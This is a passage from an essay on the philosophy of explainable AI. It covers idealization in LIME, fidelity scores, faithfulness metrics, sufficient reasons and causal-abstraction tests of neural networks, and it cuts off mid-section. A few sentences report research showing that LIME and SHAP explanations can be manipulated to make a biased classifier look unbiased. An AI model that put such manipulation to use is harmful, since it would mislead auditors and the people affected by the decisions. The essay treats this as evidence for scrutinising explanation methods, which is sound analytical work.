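Biologists have modelled the behaviour as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by refusing to help, although both do better if both help than if neither does. Suppose that giving a meal lowers the donor's fitness by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 3. If two bats meet repeatedly and both play *tit for tat*, sharing in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move, each gains 2 per round. A bat that always refuses would gain 3 from such a partner in the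 first round and nothing afterwards. If w is the chance that there will be another round, a sharer paired with another sharer can expect 2/(1 − w) in total, which is more than the refuser's 3 whenever w is greater than 1/3.

To turn this into a model of evolution, biologists assume that bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and form an infinite population. The last two assumptions ensure that a strategy spreads exactly in proportion to its success. In a finite population, a good strategy can die out by chance, a process that biologists call *genetic drift*. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so offspring may not inherit their parent's strategy. Abrams (2024) remarks in *Infinite Population Models and Random Drift* that an infinite population of bats isn't coherent if taken literally. Biologists sometimes mean the limit as a population grows.

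The model shows how repeated meetings can make generosity advantageous. This pattern would be much harder to see if the model included drift, sex and group interactions. But Potochnik stresses that whether an idealization is acceptable depends on what the model is used for. A biologist studying what natural selection contributed to a trait can assume an infinite population, as long as drift hasn't swamped the effect of selection. The same assumption can't be used to study what drift contributed, because it removes drift from the model.

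### Simplification

A careless mistake also makes a model false, so Fleisher needs a way to tell idealizations from errors. He names three benefits of idealization (simplification, flagging and focus) and treats each as a sign that a misrepresentation is an idealization. The signs are fallible, and they count only if the model also succeeds in the ordinary ways, such as fitting the data and making useful predictions.

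The ideal gas law is easier to use than the virial equation, which has an infinite series of terms. Simplification is mostly a convenience for gases, but in other sciences it is necessary. An economic model that included every influence on a recession would be too complex for anyone to understand, so it couldn't explain the recession to them.

LIME obviously simplifies the network. A person with enough time could work out one of its equations by hand, and most users see only a bar chart or a photograph with some patches visible. Steve would have no use for a complete account of the network with all its weights, even though it would be accurate.

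Fleisher concedes that simplicity on its own is weak evidence, because anyone can write down a simple falsehood. A rule that refuses everyone whose name begins with S is simpler than anything LIME produces, and it gets Steve's case right. But it isn't an idealization of the bank's software, because it fails on other applications. Here, success with other applications, rather than simplicity, distinguishes LIME's explanation from this rule.

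### Flagging what makes no difference

A *difference-maker* is a factor whose change would change the outcome. Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, argues that idealizations often draw attention to factors that are *not* difference-makers. The ideal gas law sets the effect of molecular interactions to zero. Physicists know this is false, so they understand the modeler to mean that interactions don't matter here. In a thin gas this is correct, and ignoring the interactions saves needless calculation. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, this is part of the standard justification for idealized explanations, which holds that the distortions are harmless because they affect only details irrelevant to what the model explains.

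Fleisher finds the same device in LIME, which gives most features a coefficient of zero and greys out most of a photograph. Taken literally, a zero is usually false, since the network did use those pixels. But a developer can learn from it that the pixels made no important difference to the label. When LIME leaves only the background of an animal photograph visible, she can see that the animal isn't determining the label and that something has gone wrong.

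Fleisher considers one difference between the ideal gas law and LIME. The strength of molecular interactions can vary continuously down to zero, so physicists can derive the ideal gas law as a special case of a more accurate equation, but nobody can derive LIME's equation from the network this way. Fleisher answers that Strevens himself doesn't require this feature and gives several examples of flagging without it.

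A more practical difficulty is that a flag can be wrong. Sullivan and Khalifa point out that if interactions had not dropped out of the more accurate calculation, the ideal gas law would have wrongly marked them as irrelevant. Physicists can check this with the virial equation. In LIME, a coefficient may be zero only because the user asked for a short explanation. If she allows six words, the seventh most important word gets a zero however much it matters. She can't tell from the zeros alone whether the omitted words matter, but she can check by deleting them and seeing whether the classifier's output changes.

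### Focusing on one causal pattern

Idealizations can also leave out factors that do make a difference. Genetic drift and sexual reproduction affect which traits spread among bats, but biologists studying the long-term benefit of returning favours leave both out of the model because their effects would hide that pattern.

Most events fit many causal patterns. Potochnik's example is a can of hairspray in a car on a hot day. The pressure in the can rises with the temperature, as the ideal gas law predicts. The temperature rises because the windows let sunlight in more easily than they let infrared radiation from the seats out. Both patterns are real, and which one belongs in an explanation depends on whether someone is asking about the can or the car.

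Fleisher argues that a neural network also contains a huge number of causal patterns, most of which are no use to the people affected by it. Some concern single units deep inside the network, and others involve combinations of features that no human has a concept for. Steve wants to know which of his circumstances led to the refusal and what he could do about it. LIME addresses this by considering only small changes to his application, so it gives little or no weight to features that would matter only if they changed enormously. Fleisher thinks this is usually right for an applicant, since people are more likely to manage a small increase in income than to transform their finances.

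Whether this is right for Steve depends on his plans. Suppose the equation gives no weight to his existing loans because small changes to them barely affect the software's output. If he is about to sell his house and pay off all his debts, he needs to know how that large change would affect the output, and the equation leaves this out.

The example also shows that flagging and focusing call for different readings of the same zero. In the gas law, a zero for interactions means that they make no appreciable difference, but leaving drift out of the bat model doesn't mean that drift had no effect. Potochnik (2012), in *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games*, warns biologists not to treat a model's omission of learning or development as evidence that they don't influence the behaviour. Fleisher attributes both functions to LIME, and the two are compatible if its users read a zero as "small changes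 to this made little difference near this case". Someone who reads it as "the software ignores this" makes the mistake Potochnik describes.

### Why Fleisher rejects P3

The gas and bat examples refute the general idea that a model can't give much understanding if it works differently from its target and sometimes disagrees with it. They can't refute P3 directly, because P3 is about explanation models. The three signs are meant to show that LIME's misrepresentations are of the same kind as those in science. If they are, LIME's equations can give significant understanding too, and P3 is false. Fleisher also argues that these misrepresentations can make understanding more likely, since nobody could read an equation that captured everything the network does.

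He concludes that there is "no in-principle reason" to think that explanation models give only ersatz understanding, or too little understanding for people's purposes. This is compatible with many explanations being bad. In a conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, he writes that explanation models serve as idealized representations "when things go well", and the longer paper contains a similar proviso. He does not claim that things usually go well, and he admits that successful uses may be relatively rare at the moment. He acknowledges that different methods often disagree about which features mattered most for the same decision. *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (Fleisher, 2023) calls such disagreement one of the biggest problems in the field. He also acknowledges that some methods are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately tries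 to make the explanations misleading.

These concessions affect how much Fleisher achieves by rejecting P3. If "probably" in P3 meant only that most explanations people produce today give little understanding, the premise could be true even if Fleisher is right about everything he argues. His argument works against a stronger reading, on which explanation models are unlikely to give understanding because they work differently from the original system and have imperfect fidelity. Critics need this stronger reading to reject the whole approach, because engineers may be able to fix unstable or contradictory explanations, but they can't build an explanation model that is simple enough to read and also works just as a deep network does.

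Fleisher also doesn't claim that LIME reveals how a network arrives at its answers. He thinks patterns inside the network would be unintelligible to most of the people affected, and not very illuminating anyway. So he can accept Babic, Gerke and colleagues' complaint about inner workings, at least for methods like LIME, but he disagrees that people need to understand those workings to understand why the system made a decision.

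### Are explanation models just-so stories?

Someone could accept all of this and still ask how we know that a particular explanation model has picked out a real causal pattern. By assumption, nobody fully understands the black box, so nobody can compare the explanation with a known truth. The explanation could be an untested just-so story that fits the observations so far.

Fleisher replies that scientists are in roughly the same position. They can understand the evolution of bats, the climate and subatomic particles only through models, all of which are inaccurate in some way. They trust a model if it fits the evidence, predicts well, explains a lot and has theoretical virtues such as simplicity. Explanation models should meet the same standards, and people are entitled to rely on them to the extent that they do.

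The vampire bats show how much work this can involve. The game showed that sharing *could* evolve because bats return favours, but bats might share for other reasons, such as feeding relatives who carry many of the same genes. In *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, Wilkinson (1984) studied wild bats and found that sharing depended equally, and independently, on how closely two bats were related and how much opportunity they had to return the favour. Other biologists suggested that bats feed non-relatives because they mistake them for relatives, because they help everyone in their group or because hungry bats harass them. To test these ideas in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson withheld food from 20 bats, one at a time, over two years. Help received in the past predicted donations better than relatedness or harassment did.

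Later evidence supported reciprocity but changed the account of how it works. Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) put together female bats that had never met and watched them for 15 months. New food-sharing relationships were rare, but those that formed were reciprocal, and the bats had groomed each other increasingly often before the first donation of food. The bats seem to start with small favours and move on to larger ones, which is more cautious than tit for tat. *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats*, a thesis, argues that "overly literal translations of game theory strategies" had made it harder for biologists to define and test reciprocity. Biologists who had treated the model as an exact description of the bats had been looking for the wrong behaviour.

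Biologists got this evidence by observing bats and experimenting on them, not from the game. To test an explanation model in the same way, someone has to run the black box on new inputs. If the snow made the classifier answer "wolf", replacing the snow with grass should change the answer, and an engineer can try this in a few minutes. A close fit to the variants that LIME has already used is weaker evidence, because its equation was fitted to them.

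Fleisher's reply therefore doesn't show that any particular explanation is correct. If LIME attributes the rejection of Steve's application to his income, and nobody has tested the software on new applications with different incomes, the comparison with science gives Steve no reason to believe the explanation, though it may be correct.

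## How much fidelity does an explanation model need?

If Steve asked the bank how well LIME's equation fits its software, the bank would probably answer with a fidelity score. How much the score should reassure him depends on which of these claims are true:

- **Perfect fidelity is necessary.** An explanation model that ever disagrees with the original can't justify conclusions about it.
- **High fidelity is necessary.** Some disagreement is tolerable, but not much.
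- **High fidelity is sufficient.** If the two models agree often enough, people can trust what the explanation model shows.

People who reject explanations because they "must be wrong" assume that an explanation needs perfect fidelity, which is false for most purposes. Fleisher also rejects this claim but accepts that fidelity has to be high, which is roughly right. The claim that high fidelity is sufficient is false, and it may be the most harmful of the three because many methods depend on it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, observe that methods that maximize fidelity are based on the assumption that a high-fidelity explanation will reflect any biases in the black box.

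### What a fidelity score measures

When the original gives labels, such as "approve" and "refuse", fidelity is a rate of agreement:

fidelity(g, f; p) = Pr[g(x) = f(x)], with x drawn from p.

Here f is the original, g is the explanation model, and p is a distribution that sets which inputs count and how often each occurs. In practice, researchers run both models on n inputs and divide the number of matching outputs by n. If the outputs are numbers, exact matches are rare, so researchers average the size of the disagreement instead, as LIME does with squared differences.

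Reports of fidelity often give the percentage without p, although a different p can change the percentage completely. Suppose a bank's software refuses anyone who earns less than 30,000 or owes more than 20,000, and an explanation model refuses anyone who earns less than 30,000. The two disagree only about people who earn enough but owe too much. Of 1,000 past applicants, 700 earn enough, and 14 of those owe too much. Of the other 300, 186 owe too much, which makes 200 in total.

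| Inputs counted | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 real applicants | 98.6% |
| The same applicants, with their debts shuffled at random | about 86% |
| Small variations on someone who earns 60,000 and owes nothing | 100% |
| Small variations on someone who earns 60,000 and owes exactly 20,000 | about 50% |

Shuffling lowers the score because it raises the share of people with good incomes who have large debts from 2% to 20%. In the last row, about half of the small variations push the debts over the limit, and the explanation model misses all the resulting refusals.

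All four scores are correct. The score on real applicants is the best guide to how often the explanation model will match the software on next month's applications, if those resemble the past ones. But it barely reflects the software's use of debts, because most people with large debts would have been refused for their incomes anyway. The shuffled applications reveal more about what the software depends on, though some of them combine traits that real people rarely have together.

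### Does fidelity have to be perfect?

The fidelity score is the probability that the explanation model gives the same answer as the original on a case drawn at random from p. A score of 95% therefore justifies 95% confidence in an inference about the original's output, and a score of 100% is necessary only if the inference must be certain.

Once a decision has been made, users can usually tell whether it is among the other 5% of cases, which Rudin worried they couldn't do. The bank knows that its software refused Steve, so it can check whether the equation refuses him too, and discard the equation if it doesn't. Anyone who can run the original doesn't need a second model to find out its outputs. They use the explanation model for inferences about dependence, which can be correct even when some of its outputs are wrong, as with the ideal gas law at one litre.

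Even within one neighbourhood, Fleisher requires a LIME model to be only highly faithful, not perfectly faithful. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* calls a model highly locally faithful if it classifies the vast majority of sampled variants as the original does, and perfectly locally faithful if it does so for all of them.

Requiring perfect fidelity would have ruled out every method in an early comparison by Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*. They trained a five-layer neural network on the health records of about 33,000 people to predict who had a diagnosis of depression. They then imitated the network with sets of if-then rules, using their own method, MUSE, and several others, including a version of LIME adapted to produce rules. Sullivan reports that the best method only approached 85% agreement with the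 network. In their text, Lakkaraju and colleagues report about 80% agreement for MUSE with an average of ten conditions per rule, and say that the other methods needed at least twenty conditions per rule to do as well.

They also asked 33 people questions such as whether they could be "absolutely sure" that a 65-year-old woman was healthy according to the rules. People who saw MUSE's rules answered 94.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 89.2% and 83.7% for two other methods. But answers counted as correct if they followed from the rules, regardless of the network's prediction. Because the rules and the network classified some patients differently, a participant could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the network. To be absolutely sure about the network, participants would need rules with perfect fidelity.

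### Does fidelity have to be high?

Fleisher thinks "some high degree of faithfulness is required", since otherwise nobody would accept that the LIME model represents the original successfully. Strictly speaking, there are exceptions to this requirement. Suppose the original scores applicants by doubling their income and subtracting their debts, and an explanation model does the same but then subtracts another 5. Every score it gives is 5 too low, but it still shows correctly how much each input changes the original's score.

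This exception is rather artificial, because fitting an equation by least squares would remove the constant error. If a fitted equation still agrees poorly with the original, it has usually missed something about how the outputs vary. In the multiplication from the first example, both of LIME's coefficients are zero near (0, 0), because changing one input while the other stays at zero doesn't change the product. Someone who read only the coefficients would conclude that neither input matters, although changing both together does change the output. The fit accounts for none of the variation in the original's outputs, and a user who saw this would know not to trust the zeros.

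A low fidelity score is a good reason to distrust an explanation model, but no single percentage works as a pass mark for every case. If a network labelled 80% of patients healthy, a rule that called everybody healthy would have 80% fidelity without using any information about the patients, and a model with 85% fidelity would be only five points better. If a network chose among a hundred labels about equally often, 85% would be impressive, because a rule that always gave the same label would score only about 1%.

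Where the disagreements fall also matters. An explanation model that disagrees with the original system on 5% of cases may still be right about what generally matters if those cases are scattered at random, but it may have missed an entire rule if they have something in common.

### A 95% match that misses discrimination

Suppose software decides 1,000 people's loan applications. It decides 950 of them by income alone, approving applicants above a threshold and refusing the rest. It refuses the other 50 applicants, who all earn more than the threshold, because they belong to a particular ethnic group. An explanation model that uses only the same income threshold approves those 50 and matches the software's decisions for everyone else, so its fidelity is 95%.

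Even though this explanation model has 95% fidelity, an auditor who relied on it would report that the software decides by income, and would miss the discrimination she most needed to find. Higher average fidelity wouldn't necessarily help. If there were 10,000 applicants and still only 50 such refusals, fidelity would rise to 99.5%, but the software would still discriminate against the same 50 people.

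The auditor could discover the problem by calculating fidelity separately for each group, but she would have to suspect the right group in advance. If 80 applicants belong to the group and 30 of them earn less than the threshold, the explanation model agrees with the software about only those 30, or 38%. For everyone else the figure is 100%. She could also read through the 50 disagreements and see that all the applicants met the income threshold and came from the same group. A fidelity score gives only the number of disagreements, which is less informative than the list.

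### A 100% match that names the wrong input

Now suppose that the software refuses every applicant of one race and accepts everyone else. Half the applicants are of that race, and they all live in one postcode, where no other applicants live. An explanation model that refuses everyone from that postcode doesn't use race, but it has 100% fidelity on the bank's records, so an auditor has no disagreements to examine. This is the reverse of Rudin's example, in which the explanation model used race and the original didn't.

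Correlations in real data are rarely this exact, but the example proves the point in principle, and weaker correlations can have the same effect to a lesser degree. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that at least one black box has an explanation that matches it perfectly but could still mislead people about whether to trust it. They attribute this to correlations, which let an explanation achieve high fidelity while using entirely different inputs from the black box. As Sullivan notes, Slack and colleagues (2020) also showed that LIME and SHAP explanations can be manipulated to make a biased classifier appear unbiased.

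To separate race from postcode, the auditor has to invent applicants instead of using the records. If she assigns their postcodes at random, the software and the explanation model will agree only when race and postcode lead to the same decision, which happens half the time. Fidelity falls from 100% to 50%, although neither model has changed.

High fidelity is therefore not enough to infer what the system depends on if p covers only the cases that happen to occur. It is much better evidence when p includes cases that vary the suspected inputs independently, as LIME's perturbations do if race is one of the inputs LIME changes. If the bank has removed race from the form and the software infers it from other entries, nobody can change race directly, and it is harder to ask precisely what the software "uses".

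### Faithful to the model or to the world?

The philosopher David Watson points out that making up applicants has a drawback. In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (2022), he complains that everyone wants explanations to be faithful, but few people specify whether they should be faithful to the trained model or to the process in the world that produced the data.

His example is a patient called Jack. A very accurate algorithm diagnoses Jack with a rare disease, although he has no outward symptoms and doesn't fit the usual profile. The treatment is dangerous, so Jack and his doctor want to know why, which could be a question about the algorithm or about Jack's body. Suppose they lower the heart rate in his record, change nothing else, and find that the diagnosis disappears. They have learned something true about the algorithm. But his heart rate may only be a sign of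 some unmeasured mechanism that causes the disease, in which case slowing his heart would not cure him. The edited record may even describe a biologically impossible person.

Watson thinks this ambiguity lies behind a long dispute over how to measure the importance of an input. *Marginal* measures vary an input without regard to the others, for instance by shuffling it. *Conditional* measures test whether the input adds anything once the others are known. In symbols, if X_j is the input, X_−j the remaining inputs and Y the outcome, a marginal test looks for evidence against

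X_j ⊥ {Y, X_−j},

which states that X_j is independent of both the outcome and the other inputs. A conditional test looks for evidence against

X_j ⊥ Y | X_−j,

which states that X_j is independent of the outcome given the other inputs.

Marginal and conditional measures can give opposite results in the postcode example. Shuffling race changes the software's decisions, so race is important on a marginal measure. But an applicant's postcode already reveals her race, so race has zero importance on a conditional measure. An auditor who used the conditional measure would clear software that refuses people because of their race.

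Marginal measures have their own weakness, which Watson illustrates with an example from Hooker and Mentch. If a medical model takes both sex and pregnancy as inputs, shuffling the pregnancy values creates records of pregnant men. The training data contained no such records, so the model's predictions for them may be erratic, and pregnancy may look important only because of those predictions.

Watson concludes that neither marginal nor conditional measures are better overall, because they suit different questions. Someone who suspects an algorithm discriminates should use a marginal measure, which shows how the algorithm responds to race. A researcher who trusts the algorithm and hopes it has found a new sign of disease should use a conditional measure.

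Defining fidelity as agreement with the original makes the original its target, but the ambiguity returns in the choice of p. On real records, the score reflects both what the software does and how race and postcode are related in the world. Shuffling the records removes that relation, but the score then partly reflects how the software treats people who could not exist.

### Testing lists of important inputs

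Many explanations are lists of important inputs or photographs with some patches highlighted. These have no outputs to compare with the original's, so researchers test them indirectly, usually by altering the inputs marked as important and measuring how much the original's output changes. They call the results fidelity or *faithfulness* scores. These scores bear more directly on which inputs the original depends on than a rate of agreement does.

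*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied tests of this sort to SHAP and LIME, averaging the results over many models of similar accuracy. On a dataset of Californian house prices, each method failed the faithfulness test 6% of the time. On a dataset about wine quality, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. A second score, based on rank correlations, was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine. Random explanations score about zero, so both methods did better than chance on both datasets. But a bank can't infer from good results on house prices that the same method will work on its own software.

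These figures are only as good as the tests, and the tests are hard to check because nobody knows the right explanation of a real black box. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, got round this by explaining decision trees, which people can read. They trained one tree on 50,000 simple images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. For each of 2,000 further images, they took the pixels that the tree had checked on its way to an answer as the true explanation. They then scored these explanations on four popular tests, expecting perfect results:

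| Test | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate both check whether altering pixels with more importance changes the output more. Region perturbation removes the most important regions first and measures how far the output falls. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change the explanation predicts and the change that occurs. On the black backgrounds, infidelity ranged from 0 to 481 across images.

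Blacking out part of an image with a black background leaves it much like the images the tree learned from. Doing the same to a textured image makes it unlike them, and three of the four scores got much worse. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that these tests are not reliable enough for real use. They add that two earlier studies, which checked such tests against lists of desirable properties, also found them inadequate.

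The result is a little less damning than it looks, because the "true" explanations may not have deserved perfect scores. The tree did check those pixels, but the study weighted each pixel by how well it had helped to sort the training images, not by how much it affected the answer for one particular image. If both branches after a pixel lead to the same answer, altering the pixel changes nothing, and a good test should reflect this. So some of the shortfall may come from the weights. The wide disagreement between the tests is harder to excuse.

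The tests disagree partly because they measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight tests and shows that some can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Among the tests it discusses, *sufficiency* measures how much of the original system's score remains when only the named inputs are kept, and *comprehensiveness* measures how far the score falls when those inputs are removed.

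Suppose an applicant has a low income, large debts and missed payments, and the software gives her a refusal score of 1.0. "Removing" a problem means replacing it with an unproblematic value. One explanation blames her income and another her debts:

| Explanation | Score if only this problem remains | Score if only this problem is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Debts | 0.3 | 0.6 |

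Income does better on sufficiency because it produces a score of 0.6 on its own, while debts alone produce only 0.3. Debts do better on comprehensiveness because removing them lowers the score by 0.4, while removing the low income lowers it by only 0.1. This can happen if debts and missed payments are much worse together than separately. Both explanations are accurate, but they support different claims. The first supports "your income was enough to make refusal likely", and the second supports "your chances would have been much better without the debts". A list of important inputs doesn't show which claim the bank is making.

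Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is typical. They say the demand for faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which inputs to compare the case with, and how to combine the results, none of which would be settled by a better test.

The choice of comparison has practical consequences in American lending, where a bank that refuses someone must tell her the main reasons. The official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and gives two acceptable methods as examples. A bank may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, even though both describe the software accurately. Suppose the applicant scored 20 points for income and 10 for payment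 history. If people who just passed averaged 30 and 25, her main problem was payment history, where she fell 15 points short. If all applicants averaged 45 and 28, it was income, where she fell 25 points short.

### Is it too hard to find faithful, simple explanations?

Some of the proofs that Oh cites against simple and faithful explanations come from Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. They study one exact kind of explanation, called a *sufficient reason*. A set S of inputs is a sufficient reason for a decision about x if keeping those inputs as they are guarantees the decision, whatever happens to the rest:

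f(x_S; z_S̄) = f(x) for every z.

The left-hand side is the original system's output when the inputs in S come from x and the rest come from z. For the bank that refuses anyone who earns less than 30,000 or owes more than 20,000, a low income is a sufficient reason for refusal, because no change to the debts would help. A sufficient reason for approval must include both a high enough income and low enough debts.

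A sufficient reason has perfect fidelity in the strong sense that it allows no exceptions. The obvious way to check one is to try every combination of the other inputs, but 60 yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion billion combinations. Finding the *shortest* sufficient reason also requires comparing many possible sets. Bassan and colleagues prove that this task is NP-complete for a single decision by a decision tree. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

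Decision trees are a standard example of an interpretable model, yet finding the shortest sufficient reason for a tree's decision is surprisingly hard. Finding a sufficient reason of any length is easy, because the conditions along the tree's path from top to bottom already form one. A doctor can read them in seconds, though a shorter reason may exist.

Which explanations are hard to find also depends on the type of model. For linear models, it is easy to find the smallest set of inputs that settles one decision, but hard to find the smallest set that settles every decision. The opposite is true for decision trees. For neural networks, the single decision is also the harder case.

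People who would rather study the inside of a network face similar obstacles. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that searching for small circuits within a network is typically NP-hard or worse.

These theorems imply that no efficient method is likely to deliver the shortest guaranteed explanation for every model and every case, but they don't show that guarantees are unnecessary. A critic can consistently hold that justified inferences require perfect fidelity, that perfect fidelity is usually out of reach, and that people should therefore stop making these inferences.

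The theorems also don't show that approximate explanations are poor or hard to find. MUSE's objective combines fidelity and simplicity. Maximizing it exactly is also NP-hard, but Lakkaraju and colleagues use a search that is guaranteed to reach about a fifth of the best possible value. That guarantee is weak, though the search may do much better in practice.

Some original systems can't be explained accurately using only a few of their inputs. Suppose software asks 20 yes-or-no questions and refuses anyone who gives an odd number of "yes" answers. Someone who knows 19 of the answers can only guess the result, because the remaining answer always decides it. Any explanation that names fewer than 20 questions will therefore fail, even though the rule itself can be stated in one sentence.

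Measuring the fidelity of an explanation model is much easier than finding the best one. Bassan and colleagues also consider a relaxed form of sufficient reason, the *completion count*, which is the share of combinations of the other inputs that leave the decision unchanged. This share can be very hard to calculate exactly, but anyone can estimate it by trying random combinations. With 10,000 of them, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, however many inputs the original has. The same holds for the rate at which an explanation model agrees with the original.

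Random sampling can therefore support the claim that the software almost always decides by income, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the software never does anything else. If a discriminatory rule affects one application in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 will miss it about nine times out of ten.

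## Does an explanation model need to compute a similar algorithm?

Besides imperfect fidelity, critics complain that explanation models work differently from the original, which is P1 in Fleisher's version of their argument. He says in his introduction that explanation models compute a very different *algorithm* from the black box, but in P1 he says that they do not compute the same *function*. If P1 were about the mapping from inputs to outputs, it would add nothing to P2, so it must be about the algorithm.

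### Two ways to add up the numbers from 1 to 100

Suppose the original system is a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n with a loop. It starts at 0, adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. Its explanation model is another program that uses the formula n(n + 1)/2. For n = 100, the second program multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both programs give 5,050, and they agree for every other positive whole number n.

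| | Loop | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for n = 100 | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| Change in the answer if n rises to 101 | +101 | +101 |
| Intermediate results for n = 100 | 1, 3, 6, 10, … | 101, then 10,100 |
| Answer for n = 100 if one step fails | 5,013 if it skips adding 37 | 10,100 if it skips the halving |
| Answer for n = −3 | 0 | 3 |

The formula correctly predicts the loop's answers for all positive whole numbers and how those answers depend on n. It doesn't predict the loop's intermediate results. When n is 100, the formula produces 10,100 before halving, while the loop never goes above 5,050. The formula also doesn't help predict the effects of a fault in the loop. A loop that skips 37 still gives the right answer for every n below 37, but a formula without the halving gives the wrong answer for all of them.

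The answers for −3 show why an algorithm can matter even to people who care only about outputs. The formula gives (−3)(−2)/2 = 3, but the loop adds nothing and returns 0. Someone could test the two programs on a million positive numbers without finding this difference, but would find it quickly by reading both programs.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can describe a system that processes information:

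- The *computational* level concerns what the system computes. Both programs compute the sum of the numbers from 1 to n.
- The *algorithmic* level concerns the steps. The programs differ here.
- The *implementation* level concerns the physical thing that carries out the steps. A laptop could run the loop, or a patient person could do it with a pencil.

In these terms, Páez places simple global explanation models, such as short rule lists, at the computational level only. A rule list may be a different type of algorithm from the original system, and it isn't guaranteed to use exactly the same features. The methods that produce rule lists can also return many different ones that are about equally accurate. If five quite different lists match a network equally well, they can't all describe its procedure, and probably none of them does. Páez still thinks these models can help people use the system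 sensibly.

Outputs alone can rule out some algorithms, but they can never identify exactly one. For example, if a program returns 0 for −3, it isn't simply applying the formula.

### What would count as a similar algorithm?

It is easy to tell whether two short programs follow the same steps, but much harder to say what a neural network's steps are. In full detail, a large network's algorithm consists of billions of multiplications and additions. No readable model goes through all of those, so every explanation would fail if "similar" meant "the same in every step". A more reasonable requirement is that each step in the simple model corresponds to something that really happens in the network, even if it takes the network a million multiplications.

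The theory of *causal abstraction* turns this requirement into a test. Geiger and colleagues develop the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) and want to stop researchers from telling plausible stories that have nothing to do with a network's internal workings. They compare deep networks to the weather and the economy, which also have huge numbers of interacting parts. A meteorologist can describe a cold front without mentioning air molecules. Her description is good if changing the things it mentions would have the effects it predicts.

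Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, apply the test to a small network that compares pairs. The network receives four items and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm for this task checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and answers "yes" if the two checks had the same result. To find out whether the network also works this way, a researcher can proceed as follows:

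1. Choose a part of the network that might hold the result of checking the first pair.
2. Run the network on AABC. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no".
3. Run it on DEFF, where the first pair doesn't match, and record the state of the chosen part.
4. Run AABC again, but overwrite the chosen part with the recorded state.
5. Make the same change in the simple algorithm. It now has two results of "no match" and answers "yes".

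If the network also switches to "yes", it has passed. Researchers call the swap an *interchange intervention*, and they repeat it with many inputs to calculate the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

IIA = Pr[N(b; h ← h(s)) = A(b; v ← v(s))].

N is the network, A is the simple algorithm, b is the base input (AABC) and s is the source input (DEFF). The variable v is an intermediate result in A, and h is the part of N that supposedly corresponds to it. The arrows mean that the researcher runs A and N on b but sets v and h to the values they have for s.

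IIA is a much stricter test than fidelity. A network that had memorized every answer could match the simple algorithm's output on all inputs, but no part of it would hold the result for the first pair, so the swaps should fail.

### A test that untrained networks can pass

Networks usually spread a result over many neurons, so researchers apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the neurons' values into new variables, and look for the result among those. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the axes. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and they ask what happens when it can be nonlinear.

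They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task then matches any network that solves it, with an IIA of 100%. The most important assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that some state of each layer can produce each possible output. A powerful enough map can then recover the whole input from a layer, compute the intermediate result the algorithm requires, and select a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, although the IIA is treated as evidence that the network does.

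This also happens in practice. On the task with pairs, Sutter and colleagues got an IIA of over 80% for an untrained network with random weights. They also tested language models on sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". Their candidate algorithm uses the order of the names to pick one. With complex maps, untrained language models reached an IIA of 100%, although they couldn't do the task.

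Going back to linear maps helps somewhat. In a model with 410 million parameters, the score for linear maps followed the model's progress on the task fairly closely during training. But there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, so a linear map could miss steps that the network does compute. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be, and call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

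One of their experiments suggests a partial solution. A map scored low when they tested it on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names. New sentences with familiar names might not have revealed this, since the maps did generalize to unseen examples in the main experiments.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

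Even with stricter limits on the map, more than one algorithm can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every possible explanation. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, for instance:

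- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

These formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate results. If A and B are both true, "A or B" is true, while both halves of the second formula are false.

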